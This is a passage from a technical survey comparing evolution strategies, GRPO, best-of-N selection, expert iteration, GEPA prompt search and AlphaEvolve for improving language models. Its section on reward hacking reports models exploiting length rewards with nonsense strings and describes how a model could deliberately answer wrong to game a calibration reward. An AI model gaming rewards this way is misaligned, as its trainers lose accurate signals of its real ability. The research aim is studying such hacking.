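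Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In the paper's first version, from September 2025, ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models, with the same number of answers scored for each method. The table shows accuracy for four of the models, using the better of two group sizes for GRPO.

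| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adapted the same ES code, compared it with GRPO from another software library, and found no such lead for ES. They trained two models on four tasks, and in seven of the eight comparisons the methods finished within about 4 points of each other, usually with GRPO ahead. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO led by 22 points.

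Both papers trained two of the same models on Countdown, so their results can be compared directly. The 2025 columns are from Qiu and colleagues, and the 2026 columns are from Abdi and colleagues.

| Model | ES, 2025 | GRPO, 2025 | ES, 2026 | GRPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

With Llama, the ES results are nearly the same, and the conflict comes from GRPO, which did 23 points better in 2026. With Qwen, both methods did better in 2026, but GRPO improved far more.

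Several differences in tuning and reporting could explain this gap. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for GRPO. These included the penalty that Abdi and colleagues used, so the penalty alone can't explain the gap. Abdi and colleagues also split each batch of 200 prompts into mini-batches of 32, and they report the best validation accuracy at any point in training, whereas Qiu and colleagues report test accuracy after a fixed budget.

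Two other changes helped ES. Abdi and colleagues put the Countdown prompts into Qwen's chat format, which raised the Qwen model's accuracy. They also stored the weights in fp16, a more precise 16-bit format than bf16, and this helped on some tasks. Rounding is a likely reason. The ES software adds each update in 30 pieces of roughly 0.00002. Near 0.02, bf16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so most of these pieces would round to nothing. The spacing in fp16 is only 0.000015, so many of them survive.

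In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned both ES and GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tried four learning rates for GRPO and switched off its KL penalty. After 300 updates, ES reached 78.6% on Countdown and GRPO reached 74.5%. ES also led by 1.5 to 5.2 points on mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. The much larger lead in the first version of Qiu and colleagues' paper was therefore probably due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline.

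### Most of the movement is a random walk

ES and GRPO reach similar accuracy through very different changes to the weights. Hoy and colleagues found that training on Countdown moved the weights a total distance of 87.28 with ES and 1.00 with GRPO.

Most weights, changed slightly and at random, have little effect on the reward. ES still add noise to all of them at every update, and nothing pulls it back. With *d* weights and *T* updates, Hoy and colleagues predict an average squared distance of

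α²*Td*/*N*

For 4 billion weights, 100 updates, 30 perturbed models and α = 0.00075, the predicted distance is about 87, which matches the measured distance. After four tasks and 400 updates, the prediction is 173 and the measured distance was 173.00. Nearly all the movement is a random walk. The small part that improves the reward still adds up because its direction stays similar from one update to the next.

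The random walk is harmless at first. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the final ES and GRPO models in different proportions, and accuracy did not collapse at any of them. But noise in enough weights eventually damages the model's other abilities.

### Does the random walk cause forgetting?

Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. With ES, Countdown accuracy leveled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, which had a KL penalty, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

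The penalty is not the whole explanation, because Hoy and colleagues also found more forgetting with ES after removing it. When they trained on four tasks in sequence, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES instead gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. ES also lowered accuracy on earlier tasks. With a Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as ES trained the model on the other three tasks, but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. This comparison used a single random seed.

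In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues objected that Abdi and colleagues had used one model, one small training set and one benchmark, and suggested that the model had overfitted. When they trained three models on GSM8K with ES, average accuracy on five other tasks changed by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points, even though the weights moved more than 40 times as far as with GRPO.

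These results are less contradictory than they look, because the runs differ in length. For the runs of Abdi, Hoy and their colleagues, the table shows the typical change per weight that the random-walk formula predicts, α√(*T*/*N*). For the GSM8K runs, it shows a rough estimate based on Ba and colleagues' report that about 79% of the changed weights moved by 0.001 or less.

| ES run | Typical change per weight | Effect on other abilities |
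|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, three models | 0.0008 | +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points on five tasks |
| Countdown, 100 updates | 0.0014 | −0.5 points on MMLU |
| Countdown, 500 updates | 0.0020 | about −10% on HellaSwag |
| Four tasks, 400 updates | 0.0027 | −3.7 points on MMLU |

The table can't establish a threshold because the models and tests differ, but it is consistent with forgetting growing with the length of the walk. A trainer can shorten the walk by stopping early, lowering the learning rate or using more perturbed models.

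Ba and colleagues' models may also have forgotten less because they learned less. On GSM8K itself, ES changed accuracy by +2.9, +3.9 and −0.8 points, compared with +7.8, +7.0 and +0.5 for GRPO. Each model learned only one task, so the study doesn't contradict the losses that Hoy and colleagues found over four tasks. Ba and colleagues still see a risk for models that must learn repeatedly after deployment.

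They also tested which changes matter by resetting every weight that had moved by 0.001 or less. Performance on the trained task stayed broadly the same. The reset removed many changes, but the larger ones they kept made up about 70% of the squared distance the weights had moved.

### Accuracy over many attempts

ES look better when the model may try a problem many times. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, trained six Qwen models on GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* answers was right. ES and reinforcement learning typically scored about the same with two attempts, and ES scored higher with more. With enough attempts, the untrained Qwen-2.5 models also overtook those trained with reinforcement learning, but not those trained with ES.

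Hayes and colleagues work in the same lab as Qiu, but Ba and colleagues, who do not, found the same pattern. After training on GSM8K, a Llama model had these averages over six tasks:

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| 32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

Hayes and colleagues also report an advantage for ES with models of up to 32 billion parameters. For this comparison, they set their own ES runs against models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, so differences in the training recipes may explain part of the advantage.

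Ba and colleagues attribute the pattern to diversity among the perturbed models. Suppose one model solves a problem 10% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. If each makes one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.51 for two attempts by a single model with the average success rate of 30%. But training produces a single model, and the proof that this model retains the benefit assumes that its success rates stay close to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the perturbed models.

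A single training run can also use the two methods in turn. Ba and colleagues used ES for half of the training budget and GRPO for the other half. On four mathematics tests, the resulting model solved 52.3% of the problems in one attempt and 79.2% within 32 attempts. GRPO alone reached 52.9% and 78.0%, and ES alone reached 49.9% and 78.9%.

### Cheaper perturbations: MeZO and EGGROLL

MeZO, an optimizer from 2023, showed that a language model could be fine-tuned with little more memory than it takes to run. It uses a single noise vector per update and tries it in both directions:

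estimate = ε × [*R*(θ + σε) − *R*(θ − σε)]/(2σ)

Both runs use the same data, so the subtraction cancels the effect of how easy or hard that data is. This works well in supervised tasks with fixed texts. When the model writes its own answers, a difference in one early token can lead to two unrelated texts, so the subtraction cancels less of this effect. Ba and colleagues found no benefit from two-sided estimates on GSM8K. Qiu and colleagues note that MeZO saved memory but did not outperform other training methods.

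A population gives a better estimate but is slow on a GPU. If every perturbed model has its own version of a weight matrix, the GPU spends most of its time moving numbers instead of multiplying them. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each matrix from two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, a layer with weights *W* calculates

(*W* + σ*AB*ᵀ/√*r*)*x* = *Wx* + (σ/√*r*)*A*(*B*ᵀ*x*)

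where *r* is the rank, the number of columns in *A* and *B*. All perturbed models share *W*, so the GPU can process them together, and each needs only a small correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full noise takes 16.8 million numbers, while rank-one noise takes 8,192. The update is not limited to rank one because it adds up the noise of many models.

EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary text generation. On Countdown, with a 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent model, one GPU could run 1,024 generations in parallel with EGGROLL, compared with 64 with GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues describe the results as competitive with GRPO's.

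Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that for a matrix of that size, rank-one noise raises the variance of the estimate by only 0.098% if the reward is locally linear. In their experiments, rank eight gave no reliable gain in reward and made each update 12 to 25% slower. The size of the noise, σ, mattered much more. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100%. Qiu and colleagues used the same σ for every Countdown run, so this result casts doubt on their view that ES are insensitive to hyperparameters.

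Kaya and Hashemi also cut the number of evaluations. EGGROLL's released code evaluates each noise vector in both directions. Their version evaluates it in one direction and subtracts the average score of the other perturbed models, as leave-one-out REINFORCE does with rollouts. After the same number of updates, and half as many evaluations, their version gave similar or better results on mathematics, though two small models scored about 4 points lower on Countdown. When both versions ran for the same time, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.0% on GSM8K with their version and 65.9% with the two-direction version, because theirs completed more updates.

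### Memory, forward passes and judge calls

ES mainly saves memory, because it doesn't need several values that gradient training stores. Adam, the usual optimizer for gradient training, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the gradient adds a third number. Backpropagation also stores intermediate values for every token.

| Method | Memory beyond the weights | Answers to generate and score per update |
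|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 200 prompts, 8 rollouts each | gradient, optimizer state, intermediate values | 1,600 |
| ES, 200 prompts, 30 models | noise for one layer | 6,000 |
| EGGROLL, 1,024 models, one answer each | two thin matrices per weight matrix and model | 1,024 |
| MeZO, 200 prompts | very little | 400 |

Generating an answer takes one forward pass through the model per token. GRPO then runs the finished answer forward and backward through the model, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Each GRPO answer therefore takes about four times as much computation as an ES answer. To match the computation, Ba and colleagues gave ES 32 perturbed models for every 8 GRPO rollouts.

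ES then calls the scorer four times as often. The difference was larger in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, where ES scored 600,000 answers in 100 updates and GRPO scored 32,000 in 20 passes through the data. The extra calls hardly matter for a parser or a string match, but the fees for a paid judge could outweigh the savings in memory. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, report that ES usually matched reinforcement learning with less than 20% as many scored answers, but this comparison depends on the same GRPO and PPO baselines as their accuracy results.

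### What reward noise does to the update

Greedy decoding makes each perturbed model's answers repeatable, apart from rounding effects on the server, but the judge's scores can still vary. If the judge's error averages zero for each answer, the ES estimate stays unbiased before normalization, for the same reason a policy gradient does. The error still adds variance, but scoring many prompts reduces it.

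Suppose the perturbed models answer about half of 200 prompts correctly, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A verifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, so *J* is 0.6. The verifier shrinks the real differences between the models to 1.2 points, and its random mistakes add an error of 2.7 points to each model's score. After normalization, real differences make up only 16% of the variance of the scores. With 2,000 prompts, the error falls to 0.87 points and real differences make up 66% of the variance.

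Averaging over prompts reduces only the error that is drawn anew for each prompt. If a judge favors long pages on every prompt, ES still move the weights toward producing longer pages. As in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies the remaining noise when the perturbed models have nearly equal scores.

### Scoring several outputs together

The ES update needs only one score per perturbed model, so that score can depend on many outputs at once. For example, a trainer who wants varied bakery pages could have each perturbed model write ten pages, then score the ten as a set.

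In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used weight perturbation to train models to recognize what they know. Each perturbed model answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, states whether it knows the answer. It earns one point if the answer is right and another if the statement matches the result. They measured success with *d*′, which is 0 if the model says "yes" equally often for questions it gets right and wrong, and higher if it says "yes" more often for those it gets right. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's *d*′ from 0.29 to 1.02 and its accuracy from 35.7% to 51.2%.

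A policy gradient can handle this task by treating the two replies as one rollout and adding their log-probabilities. Park and colleagues argue that ES suit the task because backpropagation can't compute a gradient across separate conversations, but that is true only of differentiating the comparison itself, which a policy gradient doesn't need to do. ES have a clearer advantage when one score covers hundreds of outputs, because a policy gradient would have to spread that score over every token in all of them, making its estimate very noisy.

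### Do these methods hack rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES are less prone to reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer briefly, using a reward based only on how the answer's length compared with a reference answer's. For the prompt "3 + 5 =", any single character would earn the full reward. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when its KL penalty was zero or very weak, and a stronger penalty prevented this. ES reached similar rewards without a penalty and never produced nonsense. But the training set contained only two prompts and the test set eight, with four runs per setting.

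Their explanation is that ES optimize the average reward of a neighborhood of models, and an exploit rarely works for all of them. Averaging should protect against exploits that break when the weights change slightly. If an exploit earns a reward of 1 but only works while one weight stays within 0.05σ of a particular value, its average reward is at most 0.04. Other exploits survive such changes. A model that has learned to begin every answer with "Certainly", as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, will probably still do so after a slight perturbation.

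Greedy decoding may also have helped. GRPO can sample a nonsense token that has a probability of 1% and then reinforce it. ES, which decodes greedily, can reinforce the token only once it becomes the most probable choice in some perturbed model. This would delay the discovery of rare exploits but would not stop ES from reinforcing common ones.

Park and colleagues, who include Qiu, rely on the design of the reward, not on ES, to prevent hacking. They warn that if the reward counted only whether the model's statement matched its result, the model could deliberately answer every question wrong and say that it didn't know, so they also reward right answers. A stronger test of the claim would train models with ES and GRPO on the same planted verifier errors and compare their true accuracy at the same measured reward.

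## What can search over outputs and prompts achieve?

Policy gradients and evolution strategies both use scores to change a model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use the scores to choose among pieces of text a model has written. In best-of-*N* selection, the simplest version, the model writes *N* outputs for one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Other methods use scores to choose training examples, prompts or programs.

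### The ceiling on best-of-N

With a perfect verifier, best-of-*N* succeeds whenever at least one output is right. The chance of this, called the coverage, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the chance that a single output is right. If *p* is 10%, 16 outputs give a coverage of 81%.

Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 70% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among those it accepts. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. The verifier accepts 70 of the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones, so only 70/160, or 44%, of the accepted outputs are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a right output:

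*S* = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that an output is both right and accepted (0.07 in the example), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.16).

| Outputs sampled | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Imperfect verifier | 7% | 22% | 41% | 44% |

When there is only one output, an imperfect verifier reduces accuracy, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to return. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt through a judge lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

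The gap between coverage and selection can be large. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 98% coverage, but selecting its most common answer solved only about 43% of problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that extra samples can't help this method on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

### What a stricter threshold can do

A judge that gives scores from 0 to 10 lets the developer choose how high a score an output needs. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyze this choice with the ROC curve, which plots the share of right outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted at every threshold. In rejection sampling, the system draws outputs until one passes. If the threshold accepts a share *T* of right outputs and *F* of wrong ones, then

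accuracy = *Tp*/(*Tp* + *F*(1 − *p*)), and average number of draws = 1/(*Tp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

With *T* = 0.7 and *F* = 0.1, the accuracy is 44% and the system needs about 6 draws. A stricter threshold that accepts 20% of right outputs and 1% of wrong ones would raise the accuracy to 69%, but the system would need about 34 draws.

Raising the threshold further helps only if the ratio *T*/*F* keeps rising. If the ratio stays at 20 however strict the threshold, accuracy cannot exceed 69%, however many samples are drawn. The limit of this ratio as the threshold rises is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Best-of-*N* has the same ceiling. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-*N* for the same average number of samples, provided the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right.

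Results with small sampling budgets don't predict the ceiling, because they depend on the opposite end of the curve. On GSM8K, Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters to judge a smaller model's answers. The two judges selected answers equally well with few samples, but their performance differed with more.

Their theory also explains how extra candidates can reduce accuracy, as Lin and Zhang found with a reward model on MMLU-Pro. When answers are either right or wrong, this can happen on a question only if the ROC curve isn't concave. For example, the outputs with the highest scores may be right less often than those just below them if a weakness in the scorer gives some wrong outputs very high scores.

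### The winner looks better than it is

The highest score also overstates quality on average. Suppose 16 pages are equally good and the judge adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The page with the most favorable error wins, and its score is on average 1.77σ too high. If σ is half a point, the winner seems about 0.9 points better than the others, although it is no better.

If the pages differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When their true quality has standard deviation *s*, a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that the winner of 16 appears to lead the average page by 1.77√(*s*² + σ²), and that a share *s*²/(*s*² + σ²) of that lead is real. If *s* and σ are both half a point, the winner appears 1.25 points better than average but is really 0.62 points better. Scoring the winner again with fresh judge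 calls gives a fair estimate, unless the judge repeats its error.

A judge can also fail because its scores don't separate the candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four its top score, the system picks at random, and the average quality of its picks is 0.74. The judge may still look good across the whole dataset, because its scores separate easy prompts from hard ones.

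*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the verified result over four to seven flawed alternatives than over one. Some of this drop is to be expected. If a judge is right in 80% of single comparisons and its errors are independent, it picks the right candidate over five rivals only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time.

Asking more judges doesn't always help. Iyengar shows that a majority vote raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of right answers by more than that of wrong ones. He compared one call with a majority vote of nine calls, drawing a judge at random from a pool of eight for each call. On MATH-500, accuracy hardly changed. The vote multiplied the acceptance rate of right answers by 1.03 and of wrong ones by 1.05, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, the factors were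 1.07 and 0.75, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

A verifier's error rates also depend on the model that writes the outputs. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar found a similar pattern in 16 of 19 reward models with a fixed threshold. The pattern disappeared when he reset the threshold for each answer-writing model so that 90% of its right answers passed, which isn't possible with a pass-or-fail test.

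Models that choose among their own answers also fall short of coverage. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), a method that compares candidates in groups of four beat older methods on most tests, but with 128 candidates its accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends having the verifier answer directly if it does at least as well that way as by choosing among candidates. This also saves the compute needed to read the candidates.

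### Training on the accepted outputs

Best-of-*N* generates *N* samples for every request. A trainer can instead sample many outputs once, keep those that the verifier accepts, and train the model to predict them. Repeating this with the updated model is called expert iteration.

This is closely related to a policy gradient. Let *r* be a reward of 0 or 1 and *q* the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. Rejected outputs contribute nothing to the policy gradient without a baseline, so

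E[*r* ∇log π(*y*)] = *q* × E[∇log π(*y*) | *r* = 1]

The right-hand side is the gradient of the log-likelihood on accepted outputs, multiplied by the acceptance rate *q*. Training on every accepted output reproduces this factor, because prompts with a higher acceptance rate supply more examples. If the trainer instead keeps the same number of accepted outputs per prompt, the factor disappears, and a prompt with an acceptance rate of 5% counts as much as one with 50%. In the policy gradient, it would count a tenth as much.

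The match holds only for the first step, because the later steps of supervised training still use outputs from the old policy. If the model fits those outputs perfectly, it writes only accepted outputs, in the same relative proportions as the old policy did. In the example with a 10% success rate, one round raises accuracy to 44%, the share of accepted outputs that are right.

The benefit of further rounds depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. If it errs at random, independently each time it judges an output, each round multiplies the odds of a right output by 0.7/0.1 = 7, so accuracy rises from 10% to 44%, then 84%, then 97%. If it always accepts the same wrong outputs, the model writes only accepted outputs after the first round, so accuracy stays at 44%. A real model also generalizes from the accepted outputs, so it may do better or worse than these figures.

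Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that for a fixed pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty, the best policy approaches the rejection-sampling distribution as the penalty shrinks to zero. They cite an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which training on accepted outputs was competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward.

Expert iteration discards rejected outputs, while GRPO trains on them too by subtracting a baseline from the rewards. As shown earlier, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average first update but can make it less noisy. Rejections are most informative when they are rare. If seven of eight outputs pass, supervised training reinforces all seven equally, which mostly reinforces what the model already does. GRPO penalizes the failure seven times as strongly as it rewards each pass, so the update concentrates on the mistake.

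### GEPA: rewriting the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, search over prompts instead of outputs. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the model with it on a few training tasks. Record the outputs, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items.
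3. Show the prompt and these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Otherwise, score it on a validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. If a system uses several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time.

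In step 1, GEPA finds the top prompts for each validation task, removes any that another prompt dominates, and draws one of the rest at random, favoring those that lead on more tasks. This keeps a prompt that solves unusual tasks even if its average score is mediocre. Across four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average score.

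The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
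| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average is 5.9 points higher than GRPO's. Over whole runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues report that it needs up to 35 times fewer, a figure that compares the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best IFBench prompt with GRPO's entire run. Most of GEPA's rollouts only scored prompts on the validation set, and it needed 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results. These counts leave out the calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

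The largest gains came where the starting prompt left out something important. The HotpotQA system searches for documents twice, but its starting prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. In an example from GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's prompt explained that the query should look for what the first search had missed. GRPO would have to find this strategy by chance. On mathematics, where a short prompt already states the task, GEPA led by less than a point on one benchmark and lost by 6 points on the other.

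### Do GEPA's gains replicate?

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with 445 scored runs, and Qwen's rose from 82.8% to 90.4% with 430. On HotpotQA, neither model improved after 1,220 scored runs, and GEPA returned Qwen's starting prompt unchanged.

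The HotpotQA results don't necessarily conflict with the original ones. In this version, the model received ten paragraphs with each question and didn't have to search, so there was no search prompt to repair. Both models also started with scores above 81 out of 100, although the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable.

Part of the MATH-500 gain came from formatting. DeepSeek's new prompt included instructions to write only the boxed answer and to give multiple-choice answers in the form the checker required. This corrects false negatives without making the model better at mathematics. Giummarra and colleagues interpret Qwen's gain as mostly due to correctness, since Qwen solved 22 problems only with the new prompt and 3 only with the old one. They replicated GEPA's gains over a simple prompt but not its lead over reinforcement learning, because they didn't compare it with GRPO.

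Hu and Tang tested whether GEPA's validation scores exaggerate its progress. They optimized prompts for Qwen3.5-4B with 1,000 scored runs, then measured the gains on 600 new items. With 16 validation items, the results were:

| Task | Gain in validation score | Gain on new items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
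| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. But the real gain was no larger, partly because scoring each prompt on 256 items left budget for only three candidates. MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches a fixed set of prompts, did benefit from the larger validation set on TREC, gaining 11.4 points instead of 5.8.

A prompt can also overfit to its training tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a software agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, and consisted mostly of lessons about individual tasks. The prompt contained details specific to the first set of tasks and transferred badly to the next set.

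### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses scores to search over programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A programmer supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Take earlier programs from a database and put them in a prompt.
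2. Have language models propose changes to the code.
3. Compile and score the new programs.
4. Add the best correct programs to the database.

AlphaEvolve can keep its programs varied by dividing them into separate populations, called islands. It can also use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Many of its applications are in mathematics, where the evaluator can be exact. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. A program can count the ones and check for the pattern without error, so the best grid's score is accurate however many candidates the search tried.

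*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a much simpler successor, a single Python script that calls a language model once per iteration and keeps only the best program instead of a population. The first program is a basic solver that starts from many arrangements of circles and improves each one, and a separate verifier checks the results. The script beat ten records on Packomania, a public list of the best known packings, at a cost of $28. This design may suit prompts less well, since GEPA gained much more from a varied pool of candidates than from always revising the best one.

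The winner's curse applies again when a program's score comes from a limited dataset. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The chosen programs' gains were smaller on test data than during the search.

Writing a good evaluator can also take longer than running the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards so the system would find valid solutions.

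### Outputs, prompts, programs and weights

The methods differ in what remains after they finish and in how often they call the scorer. The call counts for expert iteration come from *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which used as many rollouts for expert iteration as for GRPO in two of its three comparisons.

| Method | Result | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | one output | 16 for every request |
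| Expert iteration | new weights | 19,200 in one round |
| GRPO | new weights | 24,000 per benchmark in the GEPA comparison |
| GEPA | a prompt | 1,839 to 7,051 per benchmark |
| AlphaEvolve | a program | at least one for every program it tests |

Best-of-16 needs no preparation, but after 246 requests it has made as many scorer calls as an average GEPA run, and after 1,500 as many as the GRPO runs. It also needs a scorer that works on new requests, which rules out checks that compare answers with a reference. The other methods need the scorer only during the search or training, but a GEPA prompt makes every later request longer. In the replication with Qwen, the prompt and answer together averaged 63% more tokens on MATH-500.

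Prompt search can also be combined with weight training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates GEPA with reinforcement learning and reuses outputs that GEPA has already scored. The reused outputs supplied about a third of the training rollouts and cut the time per training step from about 100 seconds to 47, not counting GEPA's own search. The highest-scoring prompt isn't always the best for training. In *P^2O*, the best prompts from a separate teacher model solved 31.7% of hard development problems, compared with 26.7% for the best prompts the policy wrote for itself. Yet the policy learned more from its own prompts, perhaps because it could more easily absorb the behavior they produced.

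### When written feedback carries more than a number

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, and only 0.29 bits if the policy passes 5% of the time. Written feedback can carry much more. For page B of the bakery example, the reward is 0, but a parser could also report the extra main heading. GEPA could use this one message to add a prompt rule that prevents the error on every later page. GRPO would learn nothing about headings until one of the pages in a group passed the check.

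Written feedback helps less when the evaluator has little to explain. A checker that compares a final answer with a reference can only report that the answer is wrong or give the right one, and the right answer to one problem is of little use on others. A judge's explanation can be as mistaken as its score. A new prompt also mostly draws on skills the model already has, which may be why GRPO did better on AIME.

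Written feedback can also be used to train a model's weights. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers, receives a critique and answers again. One method trains the model to give the improved answer on its first attempt, and another trains it to predict the critique. After training, the model answers without feedback.
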